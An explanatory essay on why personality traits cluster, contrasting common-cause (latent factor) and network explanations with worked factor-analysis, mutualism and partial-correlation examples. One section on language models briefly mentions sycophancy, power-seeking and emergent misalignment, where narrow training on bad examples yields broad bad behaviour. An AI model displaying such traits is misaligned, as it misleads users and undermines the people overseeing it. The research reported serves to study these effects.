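# Why personality traits go together: common causes or networks, in people and in language models

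## What has to be explained

In personality psychology, a trait is a broad pattern of feeling, thinking and behaving that differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. For example, people who like parties also tend to like company, talk a lot and make friends easily, and this bundle is called extraversion. Each specific way of feeling, thinking or behaving in the bundle, such as liking parties, is called a characteristic. Psychologists agree that such bundles exist but disagree about why. Some think the trait is a single underlying cause that produces all the characteristics in a bundle. Others think the characteristics produce one another, as when people who go to parties make friends, talk more with those friends, and get invited to more parties. The word "trait" refers to the pattern, whatever causes it.

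### From answers to dimensions

Most of the evidence starts from questionnaires. Respondents mark how accurately each item, a short statement such as "Make people feel at ease", describes them. R Documentation's *25 Personality items representing 5 factors* describes a public data set in which 2,800 people rated 25 such items on a six-point scale, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers go together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that people who score high on one item score no higher or lower than others on the second. *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, a worked example with ten of the 25 items, gives a correlation of .49 between "Inquire about others' well-being" and "Know how to comfort others", and .00 between "Know how to comfort others" and "Avoid difficult reading material". The table shows five of the ten items,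 three about kindness and two about ideas. The correlations within each group are clearly higher than those between the groups.

| Item | Well-being | Comfort | At ease | Ideas | Conversation | Loading, factor 1 | Loading, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire about others' well-being | – | .49 | .39 | .13 | .16 | .67 | .01 |
| Know how to comfort others | .49 | – | .51 | .15 | .23 | .75 | .00 |
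| Make people feel at ease | .39 | .51 | – | .16 | .24 | .62 | .05 |
| Am full of ideas | .13 | .15 | .16 | – | .39 | .05 | .51 |
| Carry the conversation to a higher level | .16 | .23 | .24 | .39 | – | .11 | .62 |

Ten items have 45 correlations among them, and a long questionnaire has thousands. Factor analysis is a method for summarising them. It represents the answers as if they depended on a few latent variables, or factors: variables that nobody has observed and that the analyst infers from the correlations among the observed ones. With a single factor F, and all scores put on a common scale, the model for item *i* is

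answer*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × F + u*ᵢ*

The loading λ*ᵢ* measures how strongly the item depends on the factor. The remainder u*ᵢ* is everything specific to that item, including careless answers. If the remainders are unrelated across items, an assumption called local independence, then two items share only F, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. For "well-being" and "comfort", the predicted correlation is .67 × .75, or about .50, and the observed one is .49. For "comfort" and "at ease", the predicted correlation is about .47 and the observed one is .51. The computer looks for the loadings whose products come closest to all the observed correlations.

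The square of an item's loading is the share of the variation in people's answers to that item that the factor accounts for. This is 57 per cent for "Know how to comfort others" but 9 per cent for "Spend time reflecting on things", which loads only .30 on the ideas factor. Together, the two factors account for 31 per cent of the variation in the ten items. They summarise the correlations between items well, but they summarise any one person's answer to a single item rather poorly.

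The analyst also has to choose how many factors to keep and where to put the axes, because the data don't settle either question. A standard test, which compares the data with random numbers, suggested three factors in one variant and two in another. The worked example uses two for theoretical reasons. Analysts then usually rotate the axes until each item loads mainly on one factor. Here, rotation changed the loadings of "Know how to comfort others" on the two factors from .71 and .27 to .75 and zero. The rotated and unrotated solutions reproduce the observed correlations equally well. Researchers prefer the rotated one because it is easier to read, but that isn't evidence that the rotated factors exist.

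### The Big Five

When psychologists apply these methods to a broad pool of items, they commonly find five factors. In 1981, Lewis Goldberg organised earlier findings into a common framework and named it the "Big Five" (Sibley, Luyten and Purnomo, 2011, *The Mini-IPIP6*). The five factors, with a sample item for each, are extraversion ("Make friends easily"), agreeableness ("Know how to comfort others"), conscientiousness ("Do things according to a plan"), neuroticism ("Panic easily") and openness to experience ("Am full of ideas"). Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee later proposed a sixth, honesty-humility, and their six-trait model is called HEXACO.

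The Mini-IPIP shows how clearly a short questionnaire can separate traits. Introduced in *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006), it has 20 items, four for each trait. The International Personality Item Pool's *Items in the Mini-IPIP6* lists the extraversion items as "Am the life of the party", "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", "Don't talk a lot" and "Keep in the background". The last two are reverse-scored. For *Balanced and positively worded personality short-forms* (2018), Martínez-Molina and Arias gave a Spanish translation to 518 students in Chile. All four extraversion items had loadings between .72 and .82 on one factor and close to zero on the other four, and no correlation between any two of the five factors was stronger than .27, positive or negative. Extraversion scores are also stable over time, correlating .75 with the same people's scores a year later, according to the International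 Personality Item Pool.

Some of this tidiness comes from the selection of the items. The designers of the Mini-IPIP chose items that had loaded strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Similarly, Mottus and Allerhand (2018) note in *Why do traits come together?* that the five factors reappear in many countries when researchers translate a questionnaire built to measure them, but less reliably when researchers start from each culture's own vocabulary or study small indigenous societies. Some researchers find that two, three or six factors replicate better across cultures. Even the translated scales vary in quality. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a literature review, notes that the items within each Mini-IPIP scale correlated only weakly in samples from Ukraine and Malaysia. Still, items that go together in one country mostly go together in others, and this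 regularity needs an explanation because nothing guarantees it.

The five traits are also only one level of description. Within each trait, psychologists distinguish facets, which are clusters of similar items. Some researchers also group the five traits under one or two broader dimensions, because the traits themselves correlate. Measures of openness and extraversion, for instance, typically correlate above .30, while two different measures of the same trait correlate at around .60. Liking parties therefore belongs to a small cluster within a larger one, and the correlations alone do not show that any one level is the real one.

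### Differences between people

Reading a factor as a component of the mind, something that a person has more or less of, needs further argument, as Mottus and Allerhand show with a geometrical picture. In this picture, three items are the axes of a space, with the average answer to all three at the origin. Each person is an arrow from the origin to the point that their three answers define. If the items were unrelated, the arrows would point equally in all directions, like the spines of a sea urchin. If the items correlate, the arrows bunch along some line, and more of them point towards "high on all three" or "low on all three" than anywhere else. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the line along which the arrows spread out most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. With ten items the space has ten dimensions and nobody can draw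 it, but the arithmetic is the same.

In this picture, a component is a direction that many of the arrows share. It describes a population, because measuring one person once gives only one arrow, which is not enough to calculate the correlations that a factor is based on.

Characteristics can go together for several reasons. Something inside each person may raise or lower several of them at once. Groups of people may end up in different walks of life, each of which rewards a different mix of characteristics. People who spend time together may become more alike, or one characteristic may strengthen another. Mottus and Allerhand compare personality traits to socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from education, occupation, income and neighbourhood. The score predicts a great deal, yet few people would conclude that a hidden quantity called status produces its components. More plausibly,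 the components affect one another, as when schooling helps a person get a job and the job pays for a house.

Explaining behavior by traits also risks being circular. Sibley and colleagues use the example of the link between conscientiousness and performance at work. Suppose a psychologist defines conscientiousness as a summary of planning ahead, keeping to routines and attending to detail, and then explains good work by the worker's conscientiousness. The psychologist has said only that people who plan and attend to detail do well at work that requires both. For the trait to explain anything more, it has to be something beyond the summary, and someone has to say what that is.

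Differences between people also don't show how any one person works. A between-person correlation compares people with one another, usually on a single occasion. A within-person correlation follows one person over time and shows whether, for example, that person tends to be angrier than usual when sadder than usual. The two can differ. In a 2016 study that Mottus and Allerhand describe, Epskamp and colleagues collected several reports a day on 17 personality characteristics and on physical exercise. People who felt more energetic on average also exercised more often. Within a person, feeling unusually energetic tended to come before exercise, but feeling less energetic came after it. Someone who saw only the between-person correlation might have concluded that exercise gives people energy, but over those few hours it left them with less.

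### Two explanations

The common-cause view holds that characteristics correlate because one unobserved variable influences all of them. On this view, moody people are often also anxious and prone to feeling helpless because all three tendencies express neuroticism, a propensity for negative emotion. Mottus and Allerhand liken the trait to a hidden generator that drives the visible regularities and is more powerful in some people than in others. If everyone had the same level of the trait, the characteristics would no longer correlate. If a person's level rose for a week, all the characteristics that depend on it should rise too. The view is attractive because it uses a handful of variables to account for hundreds of separate tendencies.

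According to the network view, characteristics correlate because they influence one another directly. Mottus and Allerhand give the example of sadness, anger and impulsive behaviour. People who act on impulse do things they regret, which makes them sad and angry, and lashing out in anger leaves them sad afterwards. If these links work similarly in most people, the three characteristics will correlate across the population. A factor analysis will then yield a neuroticism factor, although no single thing inside anyone corresponds to it. Influences can also cross from one trait to another. For example, self-discipline makes a person look reliable, which helps them make friends. The network view has the advantage of covering what happens in a person from one moment to the next, but it requires far more separate causes.

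Both explanations can account for the same correlations, so it matters whether a researcher has only observed a difference or has caused it. Two thermometers in neighbouring gardens rise and fall together because the weather acts on both, and warming one by hand doesn't change the other. The water levels in two tanks joined by a pipe also rise and fall together, but pouring water into one tank raises the level in the other. Someone who only recorded the readings could find the same correlation in both cases. Warming the thermometer and adding the water are interventions, which change one variable from outside and leave the rest to respond or not.

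For personality, the corresponding experiment would be to make someone like parties more and see whether they also become more talkative. On the network view they should, if liking parties influences talking directly or through other characteristics, while on the common-cause view they should not, unless the intervention raised extraversion itself. That exception is hard to rule out in practice, because nobody can change just one characteristic of a person. It is easy to observe that people who like parties talk more than others, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

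### The same question about language models

Researchers now score the behaviour of language models, the programs behind chatbots, as traits. Some use multiple-choice tests modelled on human questionnaires. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses one called TRAIT, in which a model's score on, say, agreeableness is the fraction of its valid answers that pick the more agreeable option. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, had another language model grade written answers from 0 to 100 on 24 traits, among them agreeableness, power-seeking and sycophancy. Developers train models towards some of these traits and away from others, and want to know what else changes. Hunter and colleagues found that raising one trait also changed others, on average by about a quarter as much. A more alarming case is emergent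 misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow domain leads to bad behaviour in many others.

Researchers change a model's behaviour in four main ways. A system prompt gives the model written instructions before the conversation. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples; Hunter and colleagues used 50 for each trait. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Steering adds or removes a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and leaves the trained model unchanged. Researchers can adjust the amount, and in tests on three traits, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that larger amounts gave steadily stronger expression. Such a result covers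 only the targeted trait. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), on steering Big Five traits one at a time, predicts that other traits will shift too, but leaves measuring those shifts to later work.

Factor analysis needs a population, so Hunter and colleagues made one for each of three language models from 73 to 89 altered versions of it. They found three factors in the scores. The researchers produced the differences among these "individuals" themselves, whereas questionnaire studies measure differences that already exist among people. But the interventions did not perfectly isolate single traits, as the researchers acknowledge, because an answer written to display one trait usually also shows hints of several others.

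## The common-cause view: traits produce behaviour

The psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa have worked out the common-cause view of personality in the most detail. They distinguish the five-factor model, which is the finding that ratings of personality fall into five groups, whatever the reason, from five-factor theory, which is their explanation of that finding. *The Five Factor Theory of Personality* (Costa and McCrae, 2019) describes traits as "deeper psychological entities that can only be inferred from behavior and experience". By "trait" they therefore mean the hidden cause, or underlying trait, and not the pattern.

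### Five-factor theory

The theory distinguishes basic tendencies from characteristic adaptations. Basic tendencies are dispositions with a biological basis, including the five traits and their facets. Characteristic adaptations are the habits, interests, skills, attitudes and relationships a person acquires as those tendencies interact with a particular environment. Gregariousness, a preference for company, is a basic tendency, while a gregarious person's many friends and club memberships are adaptations. The same tendency can lead to different adaptations in different places. McCrae and Costa (2008), in *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, give the example of Saudi Arabia, where women do not speak to men other than close relatives. An extraverted Saudi woman is likely to be especially talkative among her female friends.

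Biology shapes the traits, and the traits and the environment together shape the adaptations. Experience does not shape the traits in return. Outside events can change a trait only by changing its biological basis, as when a metal rod went through the brain of the railway worker Phineas Gage, or when a patient takes psychiatric medication. Ordinary changes in traits with age come from maturation.

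McCrae and Costa call this a radical position, and they defend it mostly by pointing out that the evidence against it is weak. For example, one study found that divorce made women less dominant, and another found that it made them more extraverted, although dominance is part of extraversion. They also compared Chinese people, many of whom had lived through the Cultural Revolution, with Americans born in the same years. Older and younger people differed in much the same ways in both countries. But McCrae and Costa acknowledge that other psychologists attribute this similarity to experience, suggesting that every society may expect adults to be agreeable and conscientious, and that people change to meet this expectation.

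McCrae and Costa argue that if extraversion causes individuals to go to parties, then more extraverted people should go to more parties. More extraverted people do, so extraversion "may cause party-going in individuals". They acknowledge that this argument is inductive and could be wrong. It is also a weak test, because any explanation of why party-going correlates with the rest of extraversion would pass it.

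Proponents of the common-cause view have a better answer to the charge that trait explanations are circular. A psychologist who has measured a woman's sociability can predict how cheerful she will be a year from now, and how sociable her identical twin is. Merely relabelling her behaviour would not allow these predictions. However, the predictions don't show that the psychologist measured a single thing.

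The same gap appears in an exchange about cars. The psychologist Daniel Cervone argued that if a car breaks down, "this model is unreliable" only describes the car, while "the fuel pump failed" explains the breakdown. McCrae and Costa replied that a good mechanic can see unreliability under the hood, in the poor design, shoddy workmanship and flimsy materials. That is a fair defence of abstract explanations, but a weak pump and a badly fitted hose may be separate faults, and "unreliable" would then just be a name for the two together. It would refer to a common cause only if one thing, such as a careless factory, had produced both.

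### What a single cause implies

The statistical form of the view is the one-factor model, answer*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × F + u*ᵢ*, with F now read as the underlying trait and u*ᵢ* as the item's specific part. Put all scores on a scale with an average of zero and a variance of one. The correlation between two items is then the average, across people, of the product of their two answers. Multiplying out the product gives four terms:

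answer*ᵢ* × answer*ⱼ* = λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*F² + λ*ᵢ*F u*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼ*F u*ᵢ* + u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ*

The average of F² is one, so the first term averages λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*. The two middle terms average zero if the specific parts have nothing to do with the trait. The last term averages zero if the specific parts have nothing to do with each other. What remains is

correlation*ᵢⱼ* = λ*ᵢ* × λ*ⱼ*

This equation can be solved for the loadings. The three kindness items from the earlier example, "well-being", "comfort" and "at ease", correlate .49, .39 and .51. Loadings of .61, .80 and .64 reproduce all three correlations. (They differ a little from the published loadings, which had to fit ten items at once.) This is no test of the model, however, because there are as many loadings to choose as correlations to match. A fourth item adds three correlations but only one loading. With four items, the model requires that

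*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃

since each product equals all four loadings multiplied together. Real data can violate this. Nobody observes F, so nobody can check the equation for a single item, but a set of items can contradict it.

Local independence is the assumption that made the last term vanish. It means that in a group of equally extraverted people, some may like parties more than others and some may talk more than others, but the party-lovers should be no more talkative than the rest. If they are more talkative, the one-factor model is wrong for these items. A defender of the common-cause view can then add a second, narrower underlying trait that affects only liking parties and talking, but Mottus and Allerhand observe that the view loses some of its simplicity each time this happens.

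The model also makes items interchangeable. Two items about extraversion may differ in how strongly they reflect it (their loadings), but they should be related to each other, and to the rest of a person's life, only through extraversion. Suppose extraversion correlates .40 with income. An item with a loading of .75 should then correlate .30 with income, and an item with a loading of .50 should correlate .20. *Towards More Rigorous Personality Trait–Outcome Research* requires a trait's items and facets to relate to an outcome in the same way, apart from differences in their loadings, before the trait is called a cause. If liking parties predicts income and talkativeness does not, something narrower than extraversion is involved.

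### The realist argument

Some psychologists regard latent variables as only convenient summaries. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a blog post in defence of latent variables, complains that the psychologist Revelle compared them to the Easter bunny. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that anyone who uses the one-factor model has already assumed that the latent variable exists.

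Their argument starts from the direction of dependence in the model. In a reflective model, the answers depend on the latent variable, as they do in the equation above. In a formative model, the latent variable depends on its components, as with socioeconomic status. A pay rise raises someone's status, but the higher status doesn't cause the pay rise. Psychologists could use the formative model if they only wanted a summary. They use the reflective one because they think dominance causes people to agree with "I would make a good military leader".

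When psychologists talk about measurement, they also assume that there is something to measure. If a latent variable were only the score on a particular test, a test made of items *a* and *b* would measure something different from a test made of *b* and *c*, and it would make no sense to ask whether all three items measure the same thing. A test also could not be wrong. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The theory allows that Jane may in fact be more intelligent, and can even give the probability of this. That makes sense only if there is a true answer, separate from the scores, to the question of who is more intelligent.

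Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge that this shows what users of the model are committed to, but not that those users are right. In one demonstration they cite, people tossed coins, the researcher treated the results as answers to test items, and a standard latent-variable model fitted perfectly, although no trait of the people determined how the coins landed. They also note that five continuous factors imply the same correlations as a division of people into six types. Many five-factor studies use principal component analysis, which is a formative method. It computes components from the answers, so the components cannot have caused those answers. Borsboom (2006) concludes that the Big Five could cause test scores only if they were something other than components.

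### The evidence for real traits

McCrae and Costa therefore need evidence beyond how well a model fits the data. They cite findings that the five factors recur across cultures, that raters agree about a person's traits, and that traits are stable over time and heritable.

The NEO-PI-R, a five-factor questionnaire, exists in more than 40 languages, and the same factors recur across translations. Five-factor theory predicts this because it traces traits to biology and all humans share a genome. Studies of each language's own vocabulary give weaker results, but Costa and McCrae give these less weight because a language can lack words for differences its speakers can perceive. Some languages have colour words only for dark and light, yet their speakers are not colour-blind. The recurrence of the factors is evidence against explanations that rely on local customs, but it is weaker evidence about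 whether characteristics share a cause or influence one another. If going to parties helps people make friends everywhere, party-going and having friends will correlate everywhere even without a shared cause.

Agreement between raters once mattered a great deal, because in the 1970s many psychologists believed that traits existed only in the minds of the people doing the rating. Studies then found that self-reports agreed moderately well with ratings by friends and spouses on all five factors. But raters also agree about single items, and Mottus and Allerhand report that they do so even after researchers statistically remove what the items share with the broad traits. For example, two friends of the same woman may agree that she likes parties more than one would expect from someone so quiet, which is agreement about parties rather than about extraversion. If raters agree about each characteristic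 separately, they will also agree about the total.

The same reply applies to stability and heritability. Costa and McCrae estimate that perhaps four-fifths of the variation in traits, leaving aside measurement error, is stable across adult life. In twin studies, genes account for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in trait scores. But single items are also heritable, often even without the part they share with the broad traits, and a trait may be stable because its components are. One group of researchers added up theoretically unrelated but heritable variables and found that the resulting "pseudo-trait" was substantially heritable. Heritability therefore can't show that a set of characteristics has one cause.

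None of this refutes the common-cause view. In the one-factor model, F can exist even if the specific part of an item is also stable, heritable and visible to friends. But the evidence shows only that something about personality is real, not that it is a broad trait. Better support would be a gene, brain system or experience that affects all of extraversion but not the other traits. Mottus (2020) writes that few such influences are known.

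McCrae himself has partly moved away from the simple model. *Composites Can Be Causal Too* (Van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2016) mentions his 2015 proposal that traits are unions of partly independent components, which makes a trait the result of its characteristics. The paper adds that such a trait can still have effects. For example, a student's total exam mark doesn't cause the answers on any paper, but it may decide whether the student gets into university.

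### Other places to put the cause

A common cause can also sit a level above the five traits. Extraversion and openness correlate, and in 2002 Colin DeYoung and colleagues called what the two share plasticity and proposed a neurobiological explanation for it. DeYoung's later cybernetic theory describes a person as a system that pursues goals and uses feedback to correct its course. In this theory, traits are lasting differences in how the parts of the system are set, such as how strongly the prospect of a reward moves someone to act. This gives the common cause a function, which the phrase "a tendency towards extraversion" does not.

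McCrae and Costa suspect that the broader factors mostly reflect rater bias. People who like to describe themselves as remarkable may rate themselves higher on both extraversion and openness. To test this, they analysed self-ratings of 532 adults and ratings of the same adults by someone else. A real plasticity factor should appear in both sets of ratings. Ten facets from the observers' ratings loaded on the factor, but only three from the self-ratings did, and those weakly. The five ordinary factors appeared clearly across both sets. However, in an earlier study by McCrae and Costa, people's self-rated openness correlated .25 with their friends' ratings of their extraversion, so rater bias may not explain all of the overlap.

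Aaron Lukaszewski proposes that several separate traits correlate because each adjusts to the same cue in a person's circumstances. He studied relative bargaining power, a person's ability to benefit or harm others. Someone with a lot of it risks less by being outgoing and trusting and has less reason to fear rejection. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *An Adaptationist Theory of Trait Covariation*, a summary of his 2013 study, 209 undergraduates rated their own personality, strength, attractiveness and bargaining power. Lukaszewski also measured their strength and had others rate photographs of them. The students judged their own strength and looks fairly accurately. Their perceived bargaining power was related to each trait separately, and his model accounted for most of the correlation among the traits.

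One advantage of this common cause is that researchers can partly measure it without asking about personality. But the study compared students without changing anyone's bargaining power. Outgoing students may have gained influence because they were outgoing, or they may have thought more highly of their own influence.

### Between people and within a person

Borsboom and colleagues accept that extraversion causes differences between people, but reject the inference that it therefore explains why any one of them goes to a party. In the standard model, John's extraversion is constant, so his behaviour cannot vary with it, and without covariation they see no basis for calling it a cause.

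Borsboom and colleagues argue that "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only compares Einstein with someone else, although it sounds like a statement about him alone. The same objection applies to saying that John would have stayed at home if he had been less extraverted. Height is different because a change within a person can have the same effect as a difference between two people. For example, platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Researchers have not shown this for intelligence or extraversion. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, a model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people excellently, although the number of factors governing changes over time varied from person to person.

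McCrae and Costa reply that this confuses causation with the evidence for it. They imagine a society made up entirely of clones of one well-adjusted extravert. Because the clones don't differ from one another, no correlational study could find any effect of extraversion. Yet they would talk loudly and laugh often because they were extraverted. This is a good answer to the point about constants, since a cause can have effects without varying. But it assumes that a single underlying trait in each clone produces both the talking and the laughing, and Molenaar's simulations cast doubt on that assumption.

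McCrae and Costa concede that studies measuring the same people repeatedly give only limited support for a five-factor structure within individuals. They consider this irrelevant because the genes behind lasting differences are unlikely to cause passing moods. They may be right, but if daily fluctuations have nothing to do with traits, then following one person for a few weeks cannot confirm the theory either.

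The two sides disagree less than they seem to. McCrae and Costa accept that the five-factor structure is "not to be found in the mind (or brain) of any individual", and that "he went because he is an extravert" is shorthand for some more detailed process. Borsboom and colleagues object that this process may differ from person to person. For example, two people may fail the same item on an intelligence test, one because of poor memory and the other because of trouble imagining rotated shapes. If extraversion is like that, the shorthand stands for many different causes. Weinberger later argued that a latent variable must be a cause within persons if it is a cause at all. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits him with spelling out how strong the model's assumptions are.

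### Changing one behaviour

In the one-factor model, teaching a shy man to enjoy parties changes only the part of his enjoyment that the underlying trait doesn't explain, so he becomes no more talkative or cheerful. Raising the trait itself would change each characteristic in proportion to its loading.

Five-factor theory is a little more flexible, because it allows deliberate intervention to change characteristic adaptations and says new adaptations build on earlier ones as well as on traits. The man might therefore meet people at parties, join a club and become more practised at conversation. On this view, he would have new habits but be no more extraverted, because none of this changes the biological basis of the trait.

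It is hard to think of a result that would contradict this view. Costa and McCrae accept that psychotherapy can change trait scores, but they say it does so by curing depression, which they class as a brain disease. One could likewise say that any training with widespread effects must have reached the biological basis of the traits. Experiments are also difficult to design. *A Framework for Causality in Personality* points out that if each trait has its own biological source, it is very hard even to specify a situation in which an unconscientious person would become conscientious.

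An underlying trait could respond to experience and still be the only reason its characteristics go together, so the common-cause view doesn't require that only biology changes traits.

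## The network view: behaviours and states produce one another

If the shy man who has learned to enjoy parties becomes more talkative, the network view can explain this as a result of his enjoying parties, without an underlying extraversion trait. *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium* (Cramer et al., 2012) developed this idea into a general theory of personality.

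### Components, links and flocks

Cramer and colleagues describe personality as a network of components. A component is a feeling, thought or action, such as liking people or starting conversations, that has its own causes and effects in the network. Two questionnaire items with different wording may therefore measure the same component. A trait such as extraversion is a group of components that are closely linked to one another and more loosely to the rest.

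Cramer and colleagues distinguish causal, homeostatic and logical links. In a causal link, one component directly changes another, as when talking to strangers leads to friendships. Homeostatic links keep a person in balance. For example, a long evening in company makes someone tired, so they want a quiet day, after which company appeals again. The article's subtitle, "you can't like parties if you don't like people", gives an example of a logical link. A party consists largely of people, so someone who dislikes people will find it hard to enjoy one.

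The components influence one another until their effects balance, which is the equilibrium in the article's title. A bereavement or a new job can disturb this balance, but the person tends to return to their usual level afterwards. On this view, a person's position on a trait is the level at which their components settle.

Cramer and colleagues compare a trait to a flock of birds. An observer can measure the flock's shape, speed and direction, but no bird leads it. The flock moves as it does because each bird adjusts to its neighbours.

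Antonio Terracciano and Robert McCrae titled their commentary on the article "Why Do (Some) Birds Flock?". The question is fair, because starlings flock and most eagles don't, so something in the individual bird must matter. But an inherited tendency to follow neighbours explains only why there are flocks, not why a particular flock has just turned left. Similarly, biology could determine how strongly the components of a person's personality affect one another without containing anything that corresponds to extraversion.

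In their reply to the commentaries, Cramer and colleagues contrasted traits that are "measurable like temperature" with traits that are "mereological like flocking". Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. The temperature of a room is separate from the thermometers in it and causes their readings. A flock consists of its birds, so it can't be a separate cause of what they do.

### How links can keep a trait stable

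A network theory also has to explain why people stay much the same from year to year when nothing underneath holds them in place. Simple simulations show how this could happen. In one common version, each component is either active or inactive at any moment, and its chance of being active at the next moment is

P(active) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *A*))

Here *A* is the support from the component's active neighbours, measured as the sum of the strengths of its links to them. The threshold *b* sets how much support the component needs, and e is about 2.72. The chance rises with the number of active neighbours and the strength of the links to them.

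In a network of eleven components, each linked to the other ten and each with a threshold of 3, a component with no active neighbours has a 5 per cent chance of being active. If every link has a strength of 0.2, ten active neighbours raise that chance to only 27 per cent. Even if all eleven components start out active, most will be inactive a moment later, and nearly all after a few more steps. If every link has a strength of 0.6, ten active neighbours raise the chance to 95 per cent. The network then tends to stay in the state it started in, with about 93 per cent of its components active at any time if they all started active, and about 7 per cent if they all started inactive.

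Two people with identical networks could therefore differ for a long time because one of them once had an unusually sociable year. In a population containing both kinds of people, all eleven components would correlate, the scores would be stable and a factor analysis would find one strong factor, even though the simulation contains no latent variable. An intervention that kept two of the components inactive would also affect the other nine, which would lose part of their support, and most of them would be inactive within about eight steps.

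This example shows what feedback can do, but nobody has measured such thresholds for liking parties. When the links are strong, the example also splits people into two groups, one high and one low in extraversion, whereas real scores mostly bunch in the middle. Thresholds that differ from person to person would blur the two groups. Another solution is to let each component take any level instead of switching on and off.

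### Mutualism

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model of this second kind in 2006, to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The usual explanation is a common cause, general intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues instead borrowed an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another, a relationship called mutualism. In their model, separate abilities grow during development and help one another to grow:

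dx*ᵢ*/dt = a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*(1 − x*ᵢ*/K*ᵢ*) + a*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ*/K*ᵢ*

The left side is the speed at which ability *i* grows. On the right, x*ᵢ* is its current level, a*ᵢ* its growth rate and K*ᵢ* the limit it would reach alone. The first term makes growth slow down as the ability approaches that limit. The second adds up the help from all the other abilities, with M*ᵢⱼ* as the strength of the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, and this happens at

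x*ᵢ* = K*ᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ* M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*

Each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the levels of the others.

The same equation can describe four characteristics that belong to extraversion. Suppose their limits vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, so that a person's limit for talking doesn't predict their limit for liking parties. If the characteristics don't strengthen one another, they don't correlate. If every M is 0.1, each pair correlates .27, and if every M is 0.2, each pair correlates .67. Because the correlations are all equal, a one-factor model would fit them perfectly, with loadings of .82 when every M is 0.2.

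The reason becomes clear when the four equations are solved together. With every M at 0.2, the result is

x*ᵢ* = 0.83K*ᵢ* + 0.42(K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄)

The sum in brackets is the total of four unrelated limits. All four characteristics share it because each has helped the others, so it looks exactly like a common factor. An intervention would distinguish the network from the one-factor model. If training raised the limit for liking parties by one point, liking parties would rise by 1.25 points and each of the other three characteristics by 0.42. In the one-factor model, the other three would not change.

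The model's weak point is that it has to assume the limits are unrelated. Genes or upbringing may well affect both the limit for talking and the limit for liking parties, and part of the correlation would then have a common cause. Mutualism also covers only characteristics that help one another, while the network view of personality includes links through which one characteristic holds another back.

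### The five-factor model and 240 items

Cramer and colleagues also argued that the common-cause view fits the data badly. They tested a five-factor model on 500 students' answers to the 240 items of the NEO-PI, Costa and McCrae's questionnaire. In this model, each item depends on one of five factors, the factors may correlate, and the parts of the answers that the factors don't explain are unrelated to each other.

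The test compares the variances and correlations in the data with those that the model implies. For 240 items there are 28,920 of these. The model estimates 490 quantities: 240 loadings, 240 remainder variances and ten correlations among the factors. This leaves 28,430 degrees of freedom, the number of ways the data could depart from the model. Chi-square, a statistic that summarises the misfit, should be close to the degrees of freedom if the model is exactly right. It was 60,839, more than twice as large. With this many items and only 500 people, the statistic runs about a fifth too high, which is too little to explain the gap, so the model clearly fails.

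However, almost any simple model of 240 items will be wrong in some detail, and a large enough sample will show it. Many researchers therefore ask how wrong a model is. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, which spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom and corrects for the number of people:

RMSEA = √[(60,839 − 28,430) / (28,430 × 499)] ≈ 0.048

By convention, a value below .05 counts as a close fit, so the five-factor model is acceptable as an approximation even though the same result rules it out as an exact description.

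That pass is weaker evidence of good fit than it seems. Single items tend to correlate weakly, so even a poor model can't be far wrong about most of the correlations. The RMSEA is also an average, so it can be low even when the model is badly wrong about a few hundred pairs, if it is right about thousands of others.

Defenders of five-factor theory can better object that the test refutes a stricter model than theirs. The NEO-PI has 30 facets of eight items each, and the theory treats facets as real dispositions. Two items from the same facet should therefore correlate more strongly than their shared trait implies, but the tested model assumes they don't. It also assumes that each item reflects only one trait, although McCrae and Costa have long accepted that many reflect two.

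The result still shows that five traits alone don't account for the correlations among the items. Either the items share narrower causes or some of them affect one another, and the chi-square can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### Estimating a network from questionnaires

To look for direct links, researchers need something more selective than correlations. If liking people leads to liking parties, and liking parties leads to staying out late, then liking people will correlate with staying out late even without a direct link. The usual solution is the partial correlation, the correlation left between two items when all the other items are held constant. For three items it is

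*r*₁₂.₃ = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √[(1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)]

In the earlier example of three kindness items, "well-being" and "at ease" correlate .39, but their partial correlation, with "comfort" held constant, is only .19. The other two partial correlations are .37 between "well-being" and "comfort", and .40 between "comfort" and "at ease". Much of the connection between asking after people and putting them at ease appears to run through comforting them. In a network diagram, the items are nodes, and the partial correlations are the lines between them, called edges.

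With many items, chance alone makes nearly every partial correlation differ a little from zero. In *State of the aRt personality research*, Costantini, Epskamp and colleagues recommend the adaptive LASSO, which penalises edges for their size, and weak edges more heavily than strong ones. This removes the weakest edges by shrinking them to exactly zero. If the data come from a network with few edges, each between two nodes, penalties of this kind recover that network when the sample is large enough.

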